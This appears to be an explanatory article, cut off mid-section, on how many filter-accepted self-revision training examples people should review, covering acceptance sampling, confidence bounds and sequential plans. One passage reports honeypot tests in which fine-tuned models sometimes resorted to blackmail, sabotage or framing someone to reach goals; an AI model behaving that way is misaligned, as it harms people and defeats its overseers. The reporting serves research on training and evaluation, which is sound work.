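# How many filtered training examples humans should review, and what the review can show

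## What a filter lets through and what an audit counts

Self-revision produces training data for a language model from the model's own corrected answers. The model answers a prompt, criticises the answer against written principles, and writes a new answer, called a revision, that takes the criticism into account. Developers fine-tune a model on the revisions, which means they continue training an existing model on those examples.

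Many pipelines run an automatic filter before fine-tuning. It accepts some revisions for training (the accepted pool) and discards the rest (the rejected pool). Filters make mistakes, and accepted pools are usually too large to read in full. At two minutes apiece, 100,000 revisions would take one reader more than 3,300 hours. Developers can instead audit the accepted pool by having people read a sample drawn by a stated random procedure and using it to estimate how many bad revisions got through. How many revisions people should read depends on what the developers want to learn.

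### From first answer to fine-tuning

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI*, where the "constitution" is the list of principles. They started with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it red-team prompts, which people write to provoke harmful answers. When one prompt asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it replied that breaking into the network invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Next they told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the revision advised against the attempt. Finally, they paired the revision with the original prompt, as though it were the model's first answer, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the resulting pairs.

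In "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", researchers ran critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of sixteen principles at random each time, which produced about 731,000 revisions. The method section describes no filter. Revisions from all four rounds went into the training data, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful. The researchers judged that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, but that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even when the revision was an improvement. They also scored the revisions with preference models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to score any answer. Harmlessness scores rose with every round, while helpfulness scores fell. A revision can therefore fail by leaving harm in or by making the answer less useful.

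Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) described it as central to a training method in which Claude criticises and revises its own responses. Other pipelines published in 2026 also use critique followed by revision, but assign the steps differently. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the critique consists of a rationale and a short list of required changes, and the reviser is told to use only that critique. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 criticise drafts from the smaller models they were training and decide whether to keep or revise each one. They removed some of the kept drafts so that two thirds of the examples showed a revision. They also trained on the whole trace, including the critique, because they wanted a model that criticises its own drafts when people use it.

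*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how much the revision step can matter. The researchers generated conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, and as the last step Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. They then tested the fine-tuned models in honeypots, which are staged situations where a model can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Models trained on the full pipeline misbehaved in about 1% of cases, compared with 19% for models trained on answers that skipped the final rewrite.

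### What a filter checks

Filters come in several kinds. A preference model scores each revision, and the developers keep the revisions that score above a threshold. A verifier checks something that has a definite result, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is right. A judge model is a general language model that receives the revision and written criteria, then returns a verdict or a set of marks.

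Pipelines often combine checks. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticises a stronger model's answers. The pipeline keeps a critique only if the stronger model answers correctly after reading it and a rubric check finds it relevant and useful. The rubric is needed because the stronger model may answer correctly after a vague critique that didn't help it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a filter that checks the model's reasoning as well as its answers and keeps only what is consistent with the constitution.

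*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) gives the most detailed account of thresholds. Claude Opus 5 drafted advice conversations, rewrote them against a section of Claude's constitution, and scored each from 0 to 10 for alignment and for realism. After reading a pilot sample by hand, the researchers set the minimum scores at 9 for alignment and 8 for realism. Of 4,000 advice scenarios, 1,960 became training records. The thresholds account for only part of that loss, because the model sometimes refused to draft a prompt and other rules removed records that named an AI product. The researchers also found that 33.6% of the system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation) opened with the same label, a fault that can't be seen in any single record, and they deleted records until such stock phrases appeared in under 1%.

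A filter can apply its criterion correctly and still pass poor data. Kutasov and colleagues first trained on about 10,000 transcripts of honeypot-like situations, which a judge model had filtered so that the assistant never took the bait. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%, and filtering by preference-model score did worse. They then prompted the model to answer with more explicit ethical reasoning and filtered the new transcripts by the same criterion. Training on the best version reduced the rate to about 3%. An audit that counted only transcripts in which the assistant took the bait would presumably have found both datasets clean.

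Reviewers therefore need a definition of "bad" before they count anything. Here, a bad acceptance is an accepted revision that a careful, correct review would have rejected, whatever criterion the filter used.

### Four outcomes and two rates

A revision is good or bad, and the filter accepts or rejects it, so there are four outcomes. Suppose a pipeline produces 120,000 revisions, 10,000 of them bad, and the filter accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones.

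| | Filter accepts | Filter rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good revisions | 99,000 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| Bad revisions | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 |

The filter rejects 11,000 good revisions, which wastes the work that went into them, and accepts 1,000 bad ones, which the model is then trained on.

Two percentages describe those 1,000 revisions. The filter miss rate is their share of all bad revisions: 1,000 of 10,000, or 10%. The bad-acceptance rate is their share of the accepted pool: 1,000 of 100,000, or 1%. Both figures are correct and both describe the same filter on the same day. A developer who reports "a 10% miss rate" and one who reports "99% clean data" may be running identical systems. (Research papers often give precision, the share of accepted items that are good, which is simply 100% minus the bad-acceptance rate.)

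The gap can mislead badly when bad items are rare. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) works through the same four outcomes for searches in which a program picks out documents for human review, as in legal disclosure. A relevant document that the search misses corresponds to a bad revision that slips past the filter. If 1% of a collection is relevant, and an audit establishes that the missed relevant documents make up at most 0.5% of the collection, the search may still have missed half of the relevant documents.

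Only the bad-acceptance rate depends on how good the raw revisions were. Let *b* be the share of bad items among the raw revisions, *m* the filter miss rate, and *a* the share of good revisions that the filter accepts. Then

bad-acceptance rate = *mb* / (*mb* + *a*(1 − *b*)).

In the example, *b* is 1/12, *m* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.9, which gives 1%. The calculation is easier with odds. The raw revisions contain one bad item for every 11 good ones, and the filter accepts good items at nine times the rate of bad ones. The accepted pool therefore has one bad item for every 99 good ones. If the filter stays fixed and the raw data changes, the results are as follows.

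| Bad among 120,000 raw revisions | Accepted pool | Bad acceptances | Filter miss rate | Bad-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 107,200 | 100 | 10% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 30,000 | 84,000 | 3,000 | 10% | 3.6% |
| 60,000 | 60,000 | 6,000 | 10% | 10% |

Swings of this size in the raw data are realistic. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) had three models answer 1,000 adversarial prompts, criticise their answers against articles of the French penal code, and revise them. GPT-5 judged 3.6% of the revisions from Gemini 2.5 Flash still harmful, against 21.8% of those from the much smaller Mistral 7B. These figures are rough, because a model did the judging and harm is only one way for a revision to be bad. But if the example's filter had been applied to both models' revisions, about 0.4% and 3% of the accepted ones would have been harmful,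 a sevenfold difference.

The share of items a filter discards doesn't show how many faulty ones it lets through. In *Dual Optimal* (2026), a two-stage filter removed 8.8% of the generated items. A graduate student then checked the accepted items for three types of fault and found them in 2.4%, 3.5% and 4.9% of cases, so up to 10.8% of the accepted data had at least one fault. Agreement between filters is also weak evidence of quality. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a judge model kept 2,871 of 4,413 generated records of AI agents at work, and a second judge model agreed with the first on 91 of 100 randomly chosen records. This is a sensible test of how much the result depends on the choice of judge, but it doesn't measure how often bad records are accepted, because both judges can miss the same faults.

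For the bad-acceptance rate, people have to read accepted revisions. (The miss rate also requires a count of the bad revisions in the rejected pool, and hence a sample from there.)

### What a random sample can support

A simple random sample gives every revision in the accepted pool the same chance of selection. A computer, not the reviewers, picks the items from a list of the whole pool. Reading the first few hundred records, or those that look interesting, doesn't support conclusions about the rest. The sample also has to be fresh. Lowet and Kurzeja's hand-read pilot was a sound way to set thresholds, but the thresholds then fit those records, so the same records could not also serve as an independent check. All of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees require the selection rule and the audit rule to be fixed before anyone looks at the audit's results.

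Suppose reviewers draw 300 revisions from the example's accepted pool and, for now, that they never make mistakes. Since 1% of the revisions in the pool are bad, the sample will contain three bad ones on average, but any particular sample may contain one, five, or none. The reviewers see only their own sample and have to estimate the share of bad revisions in the pool from it.

The upper confidence bound is a cautious way of doing so. Suppose the reviewers found three bad revisions. If the true rate were above about 2.6%, a sample of the same size would have less than a 5% chance of containing three or fewer. The reviewers can therefore report an estimate of 1% and an upper bound of 2.6% at a confidence level of 95%.

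The 95% confidence level describes the audit procedure. The pool and its true rate of 1% are fixed, so chance enters only through the draw of the sample, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari state for their own bounds. If reviewers repeated the whole audit many times with a fresh sample each time, the bound would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of the repetitions. In this example, that happens only when the sample contains no bad revisions, which occurs in 4.9% of draws and gives a bound of 0.99%. A single bad revision in the sample raises the bound to about 1.6%, above the true rate.

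Estimating a pool's error rate does not by itself settle whether the pool is good enough to use, though the same sample may serve both purposes. An estimate should include a figure and a range around it. *SynthAVE* (2026), on automatically labelled product data, reports a typical case in which an expert checked 400 labels and overturned 12, which gives an estimated error rate of 3.0% with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 4.7%. The expert was unsure about six more, and counting those as errors would raise the estimate to 4.5%.

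To decide whether to use a pool, someone has to set a tolerable rate of bad examples beforehand and accept that the rule will sometimes pass a bad pool or hold back a good one. With three bad revisions among the 300, the pool passes if the developers require an upper bound below 3%. It fails if they require one below 1%, even though the best estimate is exactly 1%. The pool may still meet the 1% limit, but the sample was too small to rule out a higher rate.

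Published audits often don't clearly distinguish what a filter lets through from what the audit counts. Delage and colleagues had people check 278 of the 1,000 category labels that a model had assigned to their prompts, a sample size chosen for 95% confidence and a margin of error of five percentage points. Precision was at least 82% in every category, which they judged sufficient to proceed. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a five-point margin is too wide to distinguish a bad-acceptance rate of 1% from one of 3%. The human check of a judge-model filter in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) has the same limitation. Two annotators put the filter's precision at 0.88 or higher on every dataset, which allows for a bad-acceptance rate of up to 12%, and each figure is based on at most 50 items.

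An audit can also lead to a repair. For *X-Coder* (2026), a collection of synthetic programming problems, people read 150 random items that had already been through two rounds of automatic verification. They found the reference solution wrong in 19 of them, or 12.7%, with an upper confidence bound of about 18%. A single defect that a program could detect caused 94% of the wrong test labels, so the developers added a rule to remove it before they built the final corpus. The 12.7% error rate describes the data before that repair.

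People who work with filtered data differ over what an audit should do. Some think reviewers should draw a random sample from the whole accepted pool and apply a pass-or-fail rule to it. Others think they should review risky categories more heavily. Still others think that reading examples, however many, cannot show that a dataset is safe. The first two are mostly working practices, and few people argue for one against the other. Many people use both while doubting that reading examples can show safety.

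## The first view: a random sample and a pass-or-fail rule

On the first view, developers should inspect an accepted pool the way a factory inspects a delivery of parts. Before anyone reads a revision, the developers decide how many to read and how many bad ones to tolerate in the sample. A computer draws the sample at random, reviewers count the bad revisions, and the pool goes into training only if the count is within the limit.

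Statisticians call this acceptance sampling, and it is nearly a century old. Dodge and Romig, two engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, developed it for telephone equipment. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they wanted a "definite barrier" against defective lots at the lowest cost of inspection. The US military later applied it to bullets, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency.

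In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) applied the method to human-labelled training data, and believed they were the first to do so. They had found that most annotation projects either didn't check their labels or checked a small sample without justifying its size.

The main advantage of a random sample for filtered data is that reviewers don't have to guess where the filter fails. On average, the sample contains the same proportion of bad revisions as the pool, whether those revisions are scattered evenly or all concern one topic that nobody thought of. Reviewers who instead pick out suspicious items will mostly find the faults they already suspect.

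Fixing the rule beforehand also settles the usual argument after a bad result about whether the one bad revision was borderline or the team should read a few more. In Dodge and Romig's 1941 paper, *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, inspectors used the number of defects in a sample to decide whether to accept the lot, draw another sample, or inspect everything, not to estimate the lot's quality. Dodge and Romig reported that the expense of inspecting everything pushed manufacturers to find the cause of the defects. A developer who must re-read or regenerate a failed pool has the same reason to repair the filter.

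Dodge and Romig advised against combining batches made under different conditions into one lot. For revisions, this suggests a separate pool for each model and each version of the filter. They also did not recommend sampling for vital features if inspectors could feasibly check every piece.

### Rules that allow no bad revisions

The simplest rule is a zero-failure plan, under which a pool passes only if the sample contains no bad revision. Suppose a share *p* of a large pool is bad. One randomly drawn revision is good with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all good with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developers choose a rate that they want to rule out and require that a pool with that rate pass at most 5% of the time:

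(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a rate of 5% the right-hand side is 58.4, so the reviewers must read 59 revisions. They must read 299 for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. At two minutes a revision, that is about two hours, ten hours and a hundred hours. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% adds much less reviewing than lowering the rate does. For a rate of 1%, it takes 459 reviews instead of 299.

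The formula doesn't include the size of the pool, so 299 clean reviews are equally good evidence about a pool of 100,000 revisions and a pool of ten million.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is −2.996, or nearly −3, so the formula gives a required sample of about 3/*p*. Solving for *p* gives the rule of three: if reviewers read *n* revisions and find nothing bad, the upper confidence bound on the bad-acceptance rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean reviews, the rule gives 1% and the exact bound is 0.99%. After 20, the rule gives 15% and the exact bound is 13.9%. The rule always slightly overstates the bound because both approximations err in that direction.

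Fifty is a common sample size, as in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 50 items is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, also sampled 50 examples at a time, and added a pass-or-fail rule. They used GPT-4o to extract three datasets of compensation problems from Chinese court documents. Three reviewers with legal training each reviewed one full dataset, then cross-checked half of each of the other two. As a final audit, they drew 50 random examples from each dataset, and any error among the 50 triggered a re-check of the whole dataset.

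A large pool with 1% errors passes this audit with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 5% errors, the probability drops to about 8%. So the audit will probably catch a badly flawed dataset but miss one with 1% errors. Zhang and colleagues used the audit after people had already read everything, where it makes sense as a guard against gross failure. A team that applied the same rule straight after an automatic filter would have much weaker grounds for confidence.

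The full re-check does reduce errors. Pools with many errors nearly always fail, and the reviewers then clean them, while the pools that pass usually have few errors to begin with. If the re-check finds every error, the average error rate left across many pools that all start at rate *p* is about *p*(1 − *p*)⁵⁰. This is at most about 0.7%, when *p* is about 2%.

Dodge and Romig called such a ceiling the average outgoing quality limit. They recommended it for parts that go into a common storeroom, where it doesn't matter which lot a part came from, and recommended limits on each lot when a buyer keeps the lots separate. Similarly, a developer who mixes fifty pools into one training set can reasonably care about the average, but a limit on the average doesn't protect someone who fine-tunes a model on a single pool.

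Zhang and colleagues' datasets were small, with 494, 968 and 2,246 problems, and small pools need a correction. Every good item that reviewers draw raises the share of bad items among those that remain, so a bad item becomes slightly easier to hit. If a pool of *N* revisions contains *D* bad ones, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none of them is

(*N* − *D*)/*N* × (*N* − *D* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *D* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1).

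The hypergeometric distribution applies here because the sample is drawn without replacement from a finite pool. It gives the following sample sizes for ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence when the sample contains no failures.

| Pool size | Fewest bad items that make 1% | Clean reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| 494 | 5 | 222 |
| 968 | 10 | 250 |
| 2,246 | 23 | 273 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 |
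| Unlimited | | 299 |

The smallest dataset needs about a quarter fewer reviews than an unlimited pool would, but reviewers still have to read 45% of it. As a rule of thumb, the correction for pool size matters once the sample exceeds a tenth of the pool. Klie and colleagues recommended using the exact distribution because annotation projects often work in batches of about a thousand.

### Bounds when reviewers find bad revisions

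Reviewers who read several hundred revisions will usually find something wrong, and the developers then need a bound that takes it into account. The exact method goes back to C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson, who published it in 1934. Suppose the reviewers find *k* bad revisions among *n*. The upper bound is the rate *p* at which a result this good or better would have a probability of exactly 5%:

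P(*X* ≤ *k*; *n*, *p*) = 0.05.

Here *X* is the number of bad revisions in the sample, and the left-hand side adds up the binomial probabilities of finding 0 through *k* of them. With *k* = 0, the equation reduces to the zero-failure formula, (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For larger *k*, a computer solves for *p* numerically. In the earlier example of three bad revisions in 300, the probability of finding three or fewer is 34% if the true rate is 1.5%, 15% if it is 2%, and just under 5% if it is at the bound of 2.6%.

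The rule of three extends to these cases with larger multipliers. The bound is about 4.7/*n* if reviewers find one bad revision, 6.3/*n* if they find two and 7.8/*n* if they find three. Reviewers who want to tolerate some bad revisions therefore have to read more to rule out the same rate.

| Bad revisions allowed | To rule out 5% | To rule out 1% | To rule out 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
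| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 7,752 |

Klie and colleagues strongly advised against using the simpler interval taught in many textbooks for annotation errors, because it performs badly when rates are close to zero. Its margin is 1.96 times the square root of *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*, where *r* is the observed rate. If the sample contains no bad revisions, the margin is zero, even after only 20 reviews. The interval is also too optimistic when the sample contains a modest number of errors. For the 400 labels checked in *SynthAVE*, the simple formula gives the reported interval of 1.3% to 4.7%, whereas the exact interval is about 1.6% to 5.2%.

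Intervals like these split the 5% risk between both ends. A developer who only worries that the rate may be too high can put the whole 5% at the upper end, as all the bounds in this section do. For three bad revisions in 300, this lowers the upper limit from about 2.9% to 2.6%. The exact method is also slightly conservative, because counts are whole numbers and the risk can rarely be set to exactly 5%. Klie and colleagues thought the few extra reviews were worthwhile, since approximations can give sample sizes that are too small.

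### Passing bad pools and failing good ones

A zero-failure plan guards against passing a bad pool, but it also often fails good ones. Under the 299-review plan for a limit of 1%, a pool with 0.5% bad revisions fails 78% of the time, and a pool with 0.1% fails 26% of the time. If failure means reading or regenerating the entire pool, most of that work is wasted.

Dodge and Romig showed how to reduce the waste. For lots of 1,000 pieces, they considered only plans with a 10% chance of passing a lot in which 3% of the pieces are defective. They then asked how each plan would treat pieces from a good production line, where only 0.45% are defective, if inspectors check the rest of any lot that fails.

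| Sample | Defects allowed | Good lots that fail | Average pieces inspected per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 210 | 3 | 1.6% | 223 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% | 255 |
| 290 | 5 | 0.2% | 291 |
| 325 | 6 | under 0.1% | 325 |

The plan with the smallest sample requires the most inspection overall, because more than a quarter of good lots fail it and need full inspection. Reading 170 pieces and allowing two defects requires the least. The best choice depends on the line's usual quality, and if the line produced far fewer defects, the zero-failure plan would require the least inspection.

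A developer can control both kinds of mistake by setting four numbers. The first two are an acceptable rate, at which a pool should nearly always pass, and a higher, unacceptable rate, at which it should seldom pass. The other two are the producer's risk, which is the chance of failing a pool at the acceptable rate, and the consumer's risk, which is the chance of passing one at the unacceptable rate. The developer can accept either result for a pool whose rate falls between the two, a range called the zone of indifference. In the more relaxed of the two settings that Klie and colleagues studied, the rates are 2% and 5%, the producer's risk is 5% and the consumer's risk is 20%.

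A program searches for the smallest plan, starting with no bad revisions allowed in the sample. It finds the largest sample that passes an acceptable pool at least 95% of the time and the smallest sample that passes an unacceptable pool at most 20% of the time. If the first number is at least as large as the second, the plan uses the second as its sample size. Otherwise the program allows one more bad revision and tries again. For a large pool in the relaxed setting, the search goes as follows.

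| Bad revisions allowed | Largest sample that is fair to a 2% pool | Smallest sample that catches a 5% pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 32 |
| 1 | 18 | 59 |
| … | … | … |
| 7 | 200 | 204 |
| 8 | 236 | 226 |

If the rule allows no bad revisions, a sample of three already fails too many good pools, but catching bad pools takes 32 reviews. Allowing more bad revisions slowly narrows this gap, which is nearly gone at seven. With eight allowed, any sample size from 226 to 236 meets both conditions, so the plan is to read 226 revisions and pass the pool if at most eight are bad.

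A plan's operating characteristic curve shows the chance that a pool passes at each rate of bad revisions. For the 226-review plan, the curve starts at 100% and stays almost flat until the rate reaches 2%, where 96% of pools pass. It then drops steeply, with half of pools passing at a rate just under 4%, 20% at 5%, and about 0.5% at 8%. A perfect audit would have a vertical drop, passing every pool below a set rate and failing every pool above it, but that requires reading the whole pool.

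The curve makes plans easy to compare. The table shows the 226-review plan, the 50-review rule, and a plan from NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* that allows up to three bad items in a sample of 52.

| True rate of bad items | Passes: 50 read, 0 allowed | Passes: 52 read, 3 allowed | Passes: 226 read, 8 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 36.4% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
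| 3% | 21.8% | 93.0% | 76.0% |
| 4% | 13.0% | 84.5% | 44.8% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 73.9% | 20.0% |
| 6% | 4.5% | 62.0% | 7.1% |
| 8% | 1.5% | 39.4% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 22.3% | under 0.1% |

The two small plans take about the same effort, but the one that allows no bad examples wrongly fails nearly two thirds of pools at 2%, and the one that allows three wrongly passes nearly three quarters of pools at 5%. Changing the number allowed only shifts the curve sideways, so reviewers have to read more examples to separate 2% from 5%.

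### Stopping early

Some pools are so clean or so bad that reviewers could decide well before the end of the sample. Double sampling gives them one chance to stop early. They read a first sample and pass the pool if it contains very few bad revisions, or fail it if it contains many. If the count falls in between, they read a second sample and decide based on the total from both.

Giving a pool a second chance raises the risk of passing a bad one, and the plan has to account for that. Suppose a team uses the 299-review plan, finds one bad revision, and then remembers that a 473-review plan would have allowed one. They review another 174 and pass the pool if those are all clean. Either plan alone passes a pool with 1% bad revisions no more than 5% of the time. The improvised combination passes it about 7.6% of the time, because the pool now has two ways to pass.

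Dodge and Romig calculated in advance the total chance that a lot would pass on either the first or the second sample. In one of their plans, a lot passes at once if the first sample has at most one defect, and passes after a second sample if the two together have at most seven. A lot of 1,000 pieces with 5% defective has a 5.8% chance of passing on the first sample and a 4.2% chance of passing on the second, which adds up to the 10% they permitted. They put the usual saving over a single sample at 10% to 50%, but noted that interruptions and extra handling often cancelled it. They also observed that people liked a plan that gave a lot a second chance.

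In sequential sampling, reviewers read one revision at a time and decide after each whether to pass the pool, fail it or continue. The rule comes from a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1947, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the results so far. In Klie and colleagues' strict setting, for example, the acceptable rate of bad revisions is 1% and the unacceptable rate is 3%. A bad revision is three times as likely at the 3% rate as at the 1% rate, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 3. Each good revision multiplies them by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98.

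The two risks determine when reviewers stop. The strict setting has a producer's risk of 1% and a consumer's risk of 10%, so the pool fails when the running product reaches 0.9/0.01 = 90 and passes when it falls to 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1. A large pool passes after 113 good revisions in a row. Each bad revision delays the pass by about 55 reviews, and the pool fails if five of the first 53 are bad. On a graph of bad revisions found against revisions read, the two limits are parallel rising lines, and reviewers continue while the count is between them.

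When the true rate lies between the acceptable and unacceptable rates, the count can stay between the lines for a long time. Klie and colleagues therefore recommended that reviewers stop once they have checked as many examples as the equivalent single sample would contain, and then decide by that sample's rule.

They tested the methods on two datasets in which other researchers had already counted the errors. In CoNLL 2003, which marks the names of people, places and organisations in text, 6.42% of 3,380 sentences contained an error. In IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, 2.01% of 24,799 labels were wrong. They simulated 1,000 audits for each dataset under both the strict setting and the relaxed one described above, and the table gives the average number of items reviewers would have read. The first two rows show the sample needed to estimate the error rate to within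 one percentage point (strict) or two (relaxed). The first row is for a true error rate at the acceptable level, and the second is for one at the unacceptable level.

| Method | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate, assuming acceptable rate | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |
| Estimate, assuming unacceptable rate | 1,389 | 443 | 1,993 | 501 |
| Single sample | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
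| Double sample, read in full | 720 | 314 | 758 | 350 |
| Double sample, stopped early | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential, with cap | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |

Sequential sampling saved the most reviewing when the error rate was far from the limit. CoNLL's error rate is more than twice the strict setting's unacceptable rate, and about 92 sentences were enough to fail it, compared with 585 for a single sample. IMDB's error rate of 2.01% is in the middle of the strict setting's zone of indifference, so the simulated audits gave mixed verdicts. The saving over a single sample fell to about a third. Without the cap, the IMDB audits averaged more than 600 examples in both settings, which is twice the single sample in the relaxed setting. Developers who expect their pools to fall near the limit should plan to review almost as many examples as a single sample requires.

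The individual figures need some caution. For a large pool in the relaxed setting, the search gives 226 reviews, but the table lists 305 for IMDB, about the number required if the consumer's risk were 10% instead of 20%. The strict single-sample figures also look too high for the stated risks. This has little effect on the comparison between methods, because the sequential plans seem to use the same stricter risks.

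The comparison with estimation is less fair, and Klie and colleagues' headline saving of up to 50% partly depends on it. A developer who reads 803 sentences learns the error rate to within about a percentage point, whereas reading 92 shows that the dataset fails and yields perhaps six errors to diagnose. A sequential audit also tends to stop just after a run of bad items, so the share of bad items in its sample overstates the true rate on average. To get at least a rough estimate, Klie and colleagues followed the textbook advice to read the first sample of a double plan in full, even when the verdict is already clear.

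### What a pass means

The chance that a pool is bad after passing an audit depends on how often pools are bad to begin with, so a pool that passes a 95% audit is not necessarily 95% likely to be good. The consumer's risk, β, is instead the chance that a pool at the unacceptable error rate passes. Klie and colleagues came close to confusing the two when they wrote that an accepted batch has an error rate below the acceptable level "with a chance of β".

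Suppose a pipeline produces good pools, with a bad-acceptance rate of 0.1%, and bad pools, with a rate of 1%, and every pool goes through the 299-review plan. Good pools pass 74% of the time and bad pools pass 5% of the time. The table shows the results for 1,000 pools.

| Bad pools among 1,000 | Good pools that pass | Bad pools that pass | Share of passing pools that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 667 | 5 | 0.7% |
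| 500 | 371 | 25 | 6% |
| 900 | 74 | 45 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 100% |

The audit is the same in every row and works equally well. If the filter is so poor that every pool is bad, the audit will still pass about one pool in twenty, and each of those passes will be wrong. The last row applies to a developer who keeps regenerating failed pools with the same faulty filter and auditing them until one passes.

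So the record of earlier pools matters. Dodge and Romig used a production line's history to choose a plan, and suggested taking it from at least 25 preceding lots. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, objected to the common practice of picking two quality levels and two fixed risks. He held that the risks should depend on the lot's size and other circumstances, and he modelled how quality varies from lot to lot. A developer with a new filter has no such history. If its first pool passes, the developer learns that a pool at the unacceptable rate would probably have failed.

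### Samples of 385 and 2,400

Many audits take their sample size from neither a zero-failure formula nor a two-risk plan. They use 385 or 2,400, or a number close to these, and justify it with a margin of error of five or two percentage points at 95% confidence. Both numbers come from the simple interval formula. Its margin is largest when the true rate is 50%, so a planner who knows nothing about the rate assumes 50% and solves for *n*:

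*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / margin².

A margin of five points requires a sample of 385, and a margin of two points requires 2,401. In *Statutory AI*, people checked 278 labels, which is the 385 corrected for a pool of only 1,000. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, criticized sellers of legal document search software for the same habit. They thought "a random sample of size 385" would be more direct, and that quoting the margin makes the results sound more precise than they are.

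A margin of error calculated for the worst case, in which 50% of revisions are bad, is too wide for a pool with few bad ones. At a rate of 1%, a margin of two points would run from below zero to 3%. If reviewers read 2,401 revisions and find 24 bad ones, the exact confidence interval is narrower, from about 0.6% to 1.5%. With 385 revisions and four bad ones, it runs from about 0.3% to 2.6%.

Putting the expected rate of 1% into the formula makes things worse if the planner keeps the two-point margin, because the required sample drops to 96. At a rate of 1%, a sample of 96 contains no bad revisions 38% of the time, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 3%. Klie and colleagues also warned that a sample planned for a low rate is too small if the real rate is higher, and that the planner has to guess the rate before the audit that is supposed to reveal it. For a rare fault,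 it makes more sense to choose the rate to rule out and calculate the sample size from it. A developer who wants to rule out 1% can start from 299 reviews and add more for each bad revision the plan should tolerate.

Grossman and Cormack's sharpest objection concerned recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. They warned that the quoted margin of error doesn't apply to recall. Only the relevant documents in the sample count towards a recall estimate, so its real margin can be several times larger. The same problem affects the filter's miss rate. In the earlier example, one raw revision in twelve was bad and the filter accepted 10% of the bad ones. A random sample of 385 raw revisions would contain about 32 bad ones, and a miss rate estimated from those 32 would have a margin of about ten points, twice the quoted five.

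## The second view: review the risky categories more heavily

On the second view, reviewers should check a larger share of the examples in risky categories than in the rest of the pool, because a random sample of the whole pool gives a small category few reviews. If 5% of an accepted pool concerns dangerous topics, such as weapons or overdoses, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 revisions on them. Even if all 15 are good, the bad-acceptance rate in that category could be as high as 18%.

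The case for reviewing risky categories more heavily is strongest when bad revisions cluster. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 100,000 revisions are bad, a bad-acceptance rate of 1%. If all 1,000 fall in one category of 5,000, a fifth of that category is bad. Under a rule that only counts bad revisions, this pool is as likely to pass as one with the same number of bad revisions spread across every topic. Developers usually know beforehand which topics are dangerous, which revisions the filter barely accepted and where two filters disagreed, but a simple random sample doesn't use that knowledge.

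In a stratified audit, the auditors divide the pool into strata and draw a separate random sample from each. Suppose they divide the example pool as follows.

| Stratum | Accepted revisions | Bad | Bad-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky topics | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |
| Ordinary topics | 95,000 | 500 | 0.53% |
| Whole pool | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

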